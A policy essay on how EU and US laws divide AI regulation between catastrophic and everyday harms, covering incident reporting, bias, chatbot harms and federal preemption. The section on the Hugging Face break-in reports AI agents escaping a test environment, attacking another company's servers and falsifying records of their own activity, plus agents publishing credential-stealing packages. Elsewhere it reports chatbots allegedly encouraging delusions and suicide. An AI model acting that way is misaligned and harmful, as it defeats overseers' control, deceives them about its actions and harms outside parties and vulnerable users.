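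In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postpones the requirements for the listed sensitive uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The model rules have applied since August 2025 but largely leave out discrimination, and the requirements that were supposed to handle it better do not apply yet.

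The delay happened because European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. European Parliament Research reports that they had published only one by October 2026. The Parliament approved the postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and its *AI Act* (2026) describes the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. Not all critics want the requirements sooner. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are already too demanding and that the EU mostly gave itself more time. A single merged statute would have needed the same standards, so separating models from systems did not cause this gap in timing.

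The Omnibus also partly addresses CDT's complaint that product makers lack information. The maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. The Omnibus adds fines for breaching this duty. A recruitment company could use the agreement to obtain the developer's bias tests or to run its own, but not to make the developer retrain the model. The duty does not cover products outside the high-risk category.

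### Privacy law and bias testing

The GDPR protects personal data, so it addresses privacy more directly than discrimination. CDT points out that even its application to privacy is unsettled. European data-protection authorities decide case by case whether a trained model still contains personal data, and an anonymous model falls outside the regulation.

The GDPR can also make bias harder to find. A company that wants to know whether its product treats ethnic groups differently may need data about ethnicity, which the GDPR tightly restricts. The AI Act already allowed makers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends the permission to developers of models and to other AI systems, subject to strict safeguards. This gives developers a clearer legal basis for testing their models, but the Omnibus adds that the permission "does not create any obligation"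 to look for bias or correct it.

### When a chatbot is also a search engine

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The term has a different meaning here and covers harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and mental well-being that comes from how a service works or how people use it. The definition does not require advanced capabilities or sudden harm. Of the laws the drafters named, this one suits gradual harms best.

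CDT objected that it would cover a model only if the developer also ran a very large platform or search engine, and not all developers do. CDT also cited an early analysis of platforms' risk reports, which found that the reports focused on what users post and neglected the platforms' own design.

The first objection is weaker now. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027, including independent audits and data access for approved outside researchers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives an example of how researchers can use that access: AlgorithmWatch is investigating whether Google's AI-written search summaries harm media pluralism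 by taking readers away from news sites. That harm would be gradual, and no single summary would reveal it.

The designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, but many people use ChatGPT without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not decided. If another company buys access to the same model and builds a small product on it, the designation does not cover that product.

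The Digital Markets Act offers the least help. It restrains dominant technology companies, known as gatekeepers, but CDT notes that it does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI could become a gatekeeper for search, which would add competition duties but not address discrimination.

Under the Omnibus, the AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI systems that are part of very large platforms or search engines, so one office can examine both model and product in those cases. The Commission has a role in enforcing both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, but according to the preamble of the Omnibus, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI's search assessment revealed a bias that came from the underlying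 model, officials could need OpenAI's consent to use that finding in a case under the AI Act.

### A biased model in a letting agency

A software company builds a tool on another company's frontier model and sells it to 1,000 letting agencies. The tool reads enquiries about flats and suggests which ones staff should answer first. It does not assess anyone's finances, so it is not a credit-scoring system, and private letting is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The model has a slight bias against messages written in a style common among one ethnic minority.

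If, to use invented numbers, the tool handles 200,000 enquiries a year from members of this minority, and the bias denies one in 50 of them a viewing, 4,000 people miss out. That is only about four a year at each agency, so nobody might notice.

| Who | What they must do | What they need not do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Consider non-discrimination when listing possible systemic risks, if it has signed the Code | Test for this bias, if it decides that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities |
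| Software company | Support staff training in AI; follow the GDPR | Manage risks or check for bias as the maker of a high-risk system would |
| Letting agencies | Support staff training in AI; follow the GDPR; avoid ethnic discrimination | Assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights |
| AI Office | Supervise the model | Supervise the tool, because a different company made it |
| National AI authority | Enforce the few AI Act duties that apply to the tool | Check it against the high-risk requirements |

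A national equality body might step in. Under the Omnibus, it can ask the AI authority for any documents the Act requires, and the authority must obtain them from the company if necessary. But the Act requires almost no documents about a tool like this one, so the equality body would have to rely on its powers under other laws.

The software company's duties would be very different if it sold the same tool to recruiters, even though the model and its bias would be the same. From December 2027, it would have to manage the tool's risks, check for bias and reach a written agreement with the model's developer.

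Whether the split leaves a gap here depends partly on the kind of bias. EU equality law forbids ethnic discrimination in housing, including practices that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage. General law therefore covers ethnic bias, although someone who never hears back about a flat has little reason to suspect software. If the model instead marked applicants down for writing in a working-class style, EU equality law would generally not apply, and they would depend on any protection under national law.

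A joined regime could have required the developer to test for such biases and give the results to every company building on the model. Legislators could also have covered this tool without joining the regimes, by adding private letting to the list of high-risk uses, so the omission of letting is a choice about the scope of one regime. The developer's freedom to skip the test has more to do with the split. The drafters made testing for discrimination optional because they believed other rules would deal with it better, but the system rules they had in mind do not cover this tool.

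## What incident reports reveal and to whom

When a developer doesn't have to test for a harm before release, officials may still learn of it afterwards from incident reports. One report of a sudden disaster may be enough to start a response, but a gradual harm is harder to recognise in any single case. If someone becomes delusional after months of talking to a chatbot, their doctor usually cannot tell whether they were falling ill anyway.

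### Why one case reveals little

Suppose, using invented figures, that 40,000 of an assistant's 200 million users would develop serious delusions in a given year for reasons unrelated to it, and that the assistant raises the number by 5%, to 42,000. A clinic that normally sees 10 such patients a year would see 10.5 on average. Chance moves a count of that size up or down by about three, so the staff would not notice the increase. Across all users, chance would move the count by only about 200, so the 2,000 extra cases would stand out.

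The difference arises because random variation in a count of independent cases is roughly the square root of the count. If N is the number of cases expected without the chatbot and e is the proportional increase, there are eN extra cases and chance variation of about √N, so the ratio between them is e√N. A fairly cautious standard is that the extra cases should be three times the chance variation. To meet it, someone must hold records for a group in which about 3,600 cases were expected if the increase is 5%, or 90,000 if it is 1%.

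Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that someone knows how many cases to expect and that every case gets reported. Many people never report a harm, and others report one only after seeing similar cases in the news. The reports also have to record the same facts, such as the model version and the length of use, or nobody can combine them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, recommends collecting such information through adverse-event reporting, a term familiar from drug regulation. Officials would gather reports of harm from developers and users after a product's release, since no safety policy prevents every bad outcome. Existing agencies might already have the power to act on these reports. SB 53's findings endorse incident reporting as a way for officials to monitor AI's effects after release, but the law's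 reporting duties are much narrower than those the report recommends.

### Four triggers in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
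- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

In its proposals for amending the act, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organisation, objects that the first three categories require physical harm to have already occurred. This slightly overstates the requirement, because a catastrophic risk can also involve a billion-dollar loss of intangible property. Still, if a foreign state stole a model's weights, the developer would often have nothing to report until someone was hurt. The deception category requires no injury, but the developer must judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, which LawAI doubts any developer can do with confidence.

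Some of the harm conditions were added late. According to the September 2025 committee analysis (GovBuddy), the changes made to address opposition included limiting certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

Every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold, must report qualifying incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It need not give the model version, the number of people affected or how long the problem lasted, so officials would struggle to combine 200 such reports. The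 developer may send more information later, but LawAI finds nothing in the act that lets the office demand it.

Members of the public can also submit reports. The office links to its reporting portal from the page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is a more obvious place to report hacking than delusions. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

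Few people will see the reports, which are exempt from California's public-records law. The office and the Attorney General may share them with the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. LawAI points out that they may not share the reports with other developers whose models might have the same fault. From January 2027, the office must give the Legislature and Governor an annual report that aggregates the incidents and removes names. It can include only incidents that each qualified for reporting on their own.

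### Europe's borrowed definition

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. As LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, legislators wrote the definition of "serious incident" for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

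- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This wording fits cyberattacks poorly. If a model breaks into another company's servers, the attack may cause no harm to "property", which LawAI thinks refers to physical objects here. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds companies or courts.

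The borrowed wording helps cover harm to individuals, because a single death or serious illness is enough to meet the definition, even if the harm is not a systemic risk. The EU regulates these companies because their models might cause very large harms, but the companies may also have to report one suicide to which a model indirectly led. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code counts serious harm to mental as well as physical health.

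The Code also requires far more detail than SB 53. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a report must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, any corrective action and the root cause. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases, and give users and other companies a way to report them.

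One reason the Code gives for this constant tracking is that information may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company learns of a serious incident. That is especially likely when harm is gradual, because the relevant conversations may stretch over months.

The Code also asks for data on near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. These data can show a pattern long before enough people have been hurt to make it obvious, but they accompany a report on a serious incident that has already happened. LawAI considers it unclear whether a near miss alone would require a report, and has argued that it should if the near miss indicates a material increase in systemic risk.

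European reports are confidential, though the Act allows regulators to share information with their American counterparts. A bereaved family would not normally learn that the AI Office held a report about a similar death.

### Chatbots, delusions and suicide

Suppose that over several years, many families say the same chatbot encouraged a relative's delusions or suicide. The chatbot runs on a frontier model, and each case involves one person.

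SB 53's loss-of-control test requires both a loss of control and a death or physical injury. A suicide meets the second requirement. The act does not define loss of control, so a lawyer could argue that a model has escaped its developer's control if it disregards its safety training late in a long conversation. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would make almost any unwanted answer a loss of control. Delusions that lead to no physical injury meet neither requirement. The cases also cannot be counted together as a catastrophe, because they do not arise from a single incident. The company could therefore learn of a thousand deaths without having to report any of them as a critical safety incident.

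The act's other channels do not help much. The summaries that large developers regularly send to the state cover only catastrophic risk from internal use. The act's whistleblower protections would not normally cover an employee who raised an alarm about the deaths, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who disclose violations of other laws. A parent could submit a report through the state's portal, but officials would not have to read it.

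In Europe, the company would probably have to report a user's suicide if it accepted that its model had indirectly led to the death. Under the Code, a serious delusional illness could also be reportable. But if the company decides that the user was already ill and the chatbot made no difference, it may file nothing.

| Channel | Who receives the information | Who else may see it | Would these cases appear? |
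|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Governor, Legislature, some agencies; annual totals for the Legislature and Governor | Almost certainly not |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Only staff with a specific need | No |
| EU serious incident report | AI Office | Other authorities in some circumstances | Probably, if the company accepts that its model played a part |
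| Private lawsuit | Court and company | Public, apart from sealed material | Yes, if the user or family sues |
| State lawsuit | Court and company | Public, apart from sealed material | Yes, if the attorney general includes them |

From July 2027, California's companion-chatbot law, part of the everyday-harm regime, requires operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. This count is useful, but it would cover cases where a safeguard worked and leave out users whose distress the chatbot missed or made worse.

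Much of the public record of real cases has come from the courts. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

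A complaint can describe one person's conversations in far more detail than an annual total could, and a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. But lawsuits are a poor way to measure how common a harm is. Families sue over the worst outcomes, and only if they suspect the chatbot and can find a lawyer. A dozen suits might represent a small fraction of the people harmed. They might also include tragedies that would have happened anyway, since among hundreds of millions of users, many will become seriously ill for other reasons.

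Public databases have a similar weakness because they include only the cases that someone reported. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort reports from the AI Incident Database so that researchers can follow trends. The team compared eight language models with expert reviewers to check whether the models could sort the reports consistently. Better sorting makes the collection easier to study, but it does not add the missing cases.

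The chatbot cases do not meet the full test for a gap caused by the split, because families and states can already sue under general law. But the United States lacks earlier information about such cases. The company holds the conversations and is best placed to count the troubling ones, but SB 53 does not require it to. Sharing reports between the emergency office and a consumer-protection unit would not have helped much, because the emergency office would have had no developer reports about these cases.

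### The Hugging Face break-in

The proposals now before California grew out of much more sudden events. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and that 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI disclosed the events to the public and to the AI Office.

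SB 53 fits even this incident poorly. Hacking another company's servers does not normally cause bodily injury. Some agents falsified records of their own activity, which might have met the deception test, but only if OpenAI concluded that this showed materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI adds that public data do not confirm whether the main model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. If it was not, SB 53 would not have required a report about the model, however much damage it caused.

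LawAI attributes the European report partly to luck. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it is uncertain whether the AI Act applies to such models. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released publicly on 9 July, which made the Act apply more clearly to the incident. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident to the AI Office. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

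On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as those developers had recently reported. The agency also had to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models and independent checks on developers' safety documents. The order itself did not change what companies must report.

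LawAI responded with detailed amendments. They would:

- require reports of model escapes, autonomous cyberattacks, tampering with unreleased weights and damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was hurt;
- require reports of any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model materially contributed, if it fell within one of SB 53's categories of catastrophic risk or resulted from automated AI research;
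- cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold;
- add near misses and any other incident that the developer believed bore materially on public safety, public health or national security;
- let the Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation, compel testimony, order a developer to investigate specific questions, and publish findings;
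- replace the summaries of internal-use risk with fuller quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk.

The agency's recommendations appeared on 18 November. They call for more incident reporting, mandatory safety standards and state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom had convened the expert panel behind the recommendations after AI agents attacked governments, banks and private companies.

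California has so far adopted only part of this programme. In September, Newsom signed one law on independent organisations that check AI systems for safety and another on standards for AI auditors. Neither changes SB 53's definition of an incident. By 1 December, four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026). Newsom planned another executive order so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law.

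### What the repairs would do for gradual harms

Most of the proposed amendments would alert officials to abrupt dangers earlier. A developer would have to report a model's escape even if nobody had been hurt. The amendments would help less with gradual harms than their breadth suggests, because most of them keep SB 53's categories of catastrophic risk. Under LawAI's version, a single death could require a report, but only if it involved something like a weapon, an autonomous crime or a loss of control. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would usually still not require one.

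The agent that steals $10 from each user would also remain hard to detect. LawAI's version has no billion-dollar threshold, but a $10 theft is not "substantial property damage". The thefts would qualify only if someone added them up, and the proposal does not clearly require that.

The clause on other incidents offers more, because a developer that noticed more of its users becoming delusional could decide that this bore materially on public health and report it. LawAI ties the duty to the developer's own opinion so that companies know when they must report. But this also lets a company with doubts about the trend stay silent. A company might also argue that a slow rise in cases is a statistic, not an incident.

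The power to order investigations could be even more useful if the Legislature drafted it broadly. After seeing a few lawsuits, officials could require a developer to find out how often its model encouraged suicidal users. They would not have to wait for the company to notice a pattern or for more families to sue. The power to add new categories could also help, though an emergency-services office would have to decide that widespread small harms were part of its job.

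One of LawAI's European proposals covers gradual harm more directly. It would require reports when any of the Code's four specified risks, which include harmful manipulation, materialises or increases materially. A model that was becoming steadily better at distorting users' beliefs could then trigger a report before anyone identified a victim. LawAI thinks existing law might already support this reading and wants the AI Office to say so in its guidelines.

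In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future laws, and say California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On that view, an incident report is valuable partly because it informs legislators, even if no agency can act on it yet. This strengthens the case for collecting data on gradual harms, since legislators can hardly decide whether to regulate a harm without knowing its size.

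Regular counts would be a better way to collect those data than a separate report on every distressed user, because developers cannot diagnose their users and thousands of doubtful reports could hide the few that need an urgent response. LawAI's proposed quarterly reports have a suitable schedule, but they cover only catastrophic risks and automated AI research, so the Legislature would have to add measures such as the share of conversations in which a model encouraged self-harm. A company would have to scan private conversations for signs of mental illness to produce such a figure, and some users might then stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one that kept no records.

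## What happens when federal law replaces state law

California could require developers to count harmful conversations only if Congress did not prevent it. Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law in the United States overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all.

When federal law preempts state law, splitting AI harms between regimes can leave everyday harms unregulated. Suppose a state bans manipulative chatbots, and Congress then passes a law that requires developers to guard against catastrophes and forbids states to regulate AI models. The state can no longer enforce its ban, and the federal law doesn't replace it, because manipulation is unlikely to cause a catastrophe such as 50 deaths in one incident. Federal banking officials did something similar in 2004, when they displaced state mortgage laws.

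### Comparing the two fields

Readers can spot this problem in a bill by comparing the harms it regulates with the harms it bars states from legislating on. A harm is left exposed if states can no longer legislate on it, the federal law does not regulate it, and general law does not reach it.

In 2025, Congress considered an extreme case, a budget bill provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, with essentially no federal rules in return. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. The 2026 proposals offer more in exchange, but none had become law by 4 December.

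| Proposal | Field it would regulate | State law it would displace | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework (March) | A national rulebook for Congress to write | AI safety and discrimination rules, and some chatbot rules for children | Recommendations only |
| Great American AI Act (June) | Mainly catastrophic risk | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
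| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Catastrophic risk | Laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting | Introduced in the House, later revised |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Catastrophic risk from the most advanced models | State AI laws, scope unclear | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
| Anthropic's bill (October) | Catastrophic risk | Some state laws | Leaked draft; Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption wording |
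| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Frontier models, without binding safety standards | No stronger state laws | Not enacted |
| MONITOR Act | Approval of advanced models before release | No stronger state laws | Not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act (November) | Frontier models, including liability for unintended actions | No stronger state laws | Discussion draft |

The White House framework would preempt state law across one of the widest areas. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explains that the framework changes no law itself but urges Congress to replace the states' varied rules with a uniform approach. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that states would have to stop enforcing safety and discrimination restrictions. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend expects California and New York to lose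 some rules on companion chatbots for children, such as periodic reminders that the chatbot is not a person. States could still enforce general child-protection laws.

The Senate draft could leave a similar gap. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block certain unsafe models. Cruz said the work deals with biological and nuclear threats. If the negotiators displaced every AI-specific state law in return for rules on those threats, state laws on chatbots and automated hiring would disappear without a federal replacement.

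Anthropic's bill also concentrates on catastrophe, applying only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the company had called its preemption wording "not precise enough". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Hashim's objection is about how strong the federal rules are. Comparing the two fields would not reveal this problem, because a weak rule and a strict one can cover the same subject.

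By December the main proposals had moved away from displacing state law. The newsletter Transformer compared the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and found that none would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the newest of the three, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Laws of this kind set minimum protections that states may add to. A state ban on manipulative chatbots should survive them, since it would add a protection without weakening a federal one.

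### Would the June draft displace rules on bias and manipulation?

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office describes a ban on state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models". The draft, as quoted in MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026), uses "regulating" instead of "targeting". The difference could matter in court because "targeting" suggests that a judge should ask what the state was aiming at, whereas a law can regulate development without naming it.

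The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment. This includes choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and evaluating whether it meets the applicable safety or capability thresholds for release.

A state law that required developers to test for racial bias during training would almost certainly fall within that definition. The draft preserves civil-rights law, so an employer who used the biased model could still be liable for discrimination. But the developer would have no state duty to look for the bias, and the draft would not replace that duty, because its audits and safety frameworks concern catastrophic risk.

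A rule on manipulative chatbots is harder to classify. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer a chatbot that uses guilt to stop users from ending a conversation. The draft preserves laws on offering and using AI products, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes that laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots would be unaffected.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, is less sure, because courts might look at how a state law works in practice and not only at its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, California had banned the sale of certain meat, while federal law stopped states from regulating slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban as applied to slaughterhouses because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, any state could have regulated slaughterhouses by banning the sale of what they produced.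 Bullock infers that a chatbot law would probably be struck down if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models.

Under that test, the outcome depends partly on what it takes to stop the guilt-tripping. If the company can do it by adding an instruction or a filter to the product, the state's rule regulates the product and should survive. If the company has to retrain the model, the rule may instead regulate the developer. The company would hold most of the evidence on this point and would have a reason to argue that retraining was necessary. A rule against training chatbots to maximise the time users spend with them would be much easier to classify, because it directly regulates a training objective.

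Trahan's own account gives some support to the broader reading. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists two California laws that the draft would displace without an equivalent federal duty. One requires developers to summarise their training data publicly. The draft would confine transparency duties to frontier companies, exempting start-ups and open-source developers. The other requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark generated images, audio and video. The draft would displace only part of this law, and voluntary federal standards would replace that part.

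People encounter watermarks when they use a product, but Trahan's office treated part of the watermarking law as regulation of development. A court could treat a chatbot rule the same way. Watermarks also help people recognise fabricated media, which Kasirzadeh expects to gradually wear down public trust.

Bullock goes too far in listing Colorado's 2026 act among the laws that the draft would almost certainly displace, if that means the whole act. The act's duties to explain and review decisions apply once the software is in use, so they would be less likely to be displaced than duties it places on developers before release.

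### The narrower clause in July

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the preemption clause in the introduced version covers only state duties on AI developers concerning "frontier AI catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and independent verification, or incident reporting". The stated aim was to match preemption to what the act governs.

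The summary does not make clear whether "catastrophic-risk" describes all three subjects or only transparency. If it describes only transparency, a state could not require an independent audit of a frontier model for bias, or reports on how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm. The stated aim favours the first reading, which would leave states free to require both, but clearer wording would remove the ambiguity.

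| Possible state rule | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must test for bias during training | Displaced | Probably survives |
| An independent auditor must test a frontier model for bias before release | Displaced | Uncertain |
| No chatbot may use guilt to keep adults talking | Probably survives, unless only retraining would work | Probably survives |
| Developers must report how often a released chatbot encouraged self-harm | Probably survives | Uncertain |
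| Employers may not discriminate, with or without AI | Survives | Survives |

The July bill also regulated less than the June draft. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the June definition of catastrophic risk did not require the harm to come from a single incident. So the agent that steals $10 at a time might have counted. The July version restored the single-incident rule. It also dropped the June draft's measures on jobs, which were a rare federal attempt to track a gradual harm. They would have required employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs and the Labor Department to forecast employment in occupations sensitive to AI.

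The fields can also differ in which companies they cover. California's threshold is $500 million in revenue. The July bill's equivalent tier required revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A frontier developer with $600 million in revenue and $900 million in spending over those three years would lose its California duty to publish a safety framework without acquiring the federal one.

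Congress could avoid this kind of gap without joining the regimes, so the split does not strictly cause it. Bullock recommends "one-to-one preemption", in which federal duties on catastrophic risk replace only state duties on the same subject. A federal law on catastrophic harms could then operate alongside state laws on everyday harms. But the split does make it easier for Congress to leave a gap by mistake, because a law that covers only catastrophes can still look like a complete national framework for AI.

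### Late or invalid federal duties

Even a well-matched preemption clause can leave a temporary gap if states lose their powers before the federal duties begin. The July bill gave a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If preemption started on enactment, companies might spend six months or more without either state rules or finished federal ones. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) saw a similar risk in a frontier developer's policy blueprint, which described preemption in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk.

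The federal duties might also fail in court. The online essay *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that nothing in the July bill tied preemption to the duties that were supposed to justify it. If a judge struck down the transparency requirements, perhaps because they compelled speech, the ban on state laws could remain in force permanently. Adding a sentence that ends preemption if the duties are struck down would solve this. The June draft had a partial safeguard because its preemption expired after three years, whether or not the duties survived.

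### The case for one national rule

A developer usually trains a model once for the whole country, so one state's rule on training can affect users everywhere. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan write that AI risks "don't stop at state lines". Dean Ball, who wrote a draft preemption statute, argues that differing state rules on design, training and release discourage innovation and fragment safety work, and are hardest on start-ups and open-source developers. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it were "a unifying, preemptive statute".

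The argument that a single federal law would save developers money is weakest for frontier laws, because the three states' statutes are already so similar. State laws on chatbots and automated decisions differ much more, so replacing them would save more money, but the federal bills contain few duties that would take their place.

Bullock makes a better argument for federal action, that states lack the capacity to supervise frontier developers. The AI company xAI can satisfy California's law with a brief, general safety framework, and Illinois will let developers choose and pay their own auditors, with no licensing system to keep the auditors strict. The June draft would have let federal officials set minimum standards for both safety frameworks and auditors. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing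 body, which currently receives $15 million. But Congress could pass federal rules without removing the states' own.

### What states would give up

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports both statements. Steinhauser's principle is close to the comparison of fields, but it also requires strong federal rules.

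The larger loss from preemption may be state laws that have not been written yet. Bullock expects that as models become more capable, states will become willing to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. This matters especially for gradual harms, because legislators may need several years of evidence before they act. A list of existing state laws would therefore understate the loss. A three-year limit on preemption reduces it, but Congress could extend the limit.

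The two sides agree on several exceptions to preemption, known as saving clauses. Ball's statute, the June draft and the July bill all preserve generally applicable laws and state rules on how people use or deploy AI. The June draft expressly protected common-law claims such as product liability. The July bill added exceptions for state laws protecting minors and state rules on the government's own purchase and use of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the revision but objected that the bill still preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

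Under these exceptions, an attorney general could still sue over deceptive chatbots, and a state could still refuse to buy software for its benefits office unless the supplier showed that staff could understand and overrule the software's recommendations. But general law rarely requires a developer to look for small harms before somebody complains. To impose such a duty, a state would need an AI-specific law, and whether it could pass one would depend on how Congress worded the preemption clause.

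## Divided mandates compared with one regulator that has many goals

Even if a state were free to require developers to count harmful conversations, it would still have to decide which agency should review the figures. It could assign each regime to its own agency or both to a single AI regulator. Legal scholars and economists have studied this choice in other fields for decades, and they disagree. Some explain why problems go unaddressed when agencies have separate mandates, while others explain why an agency with several goals neglects some of them.

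### Why a shared problem may have no owner

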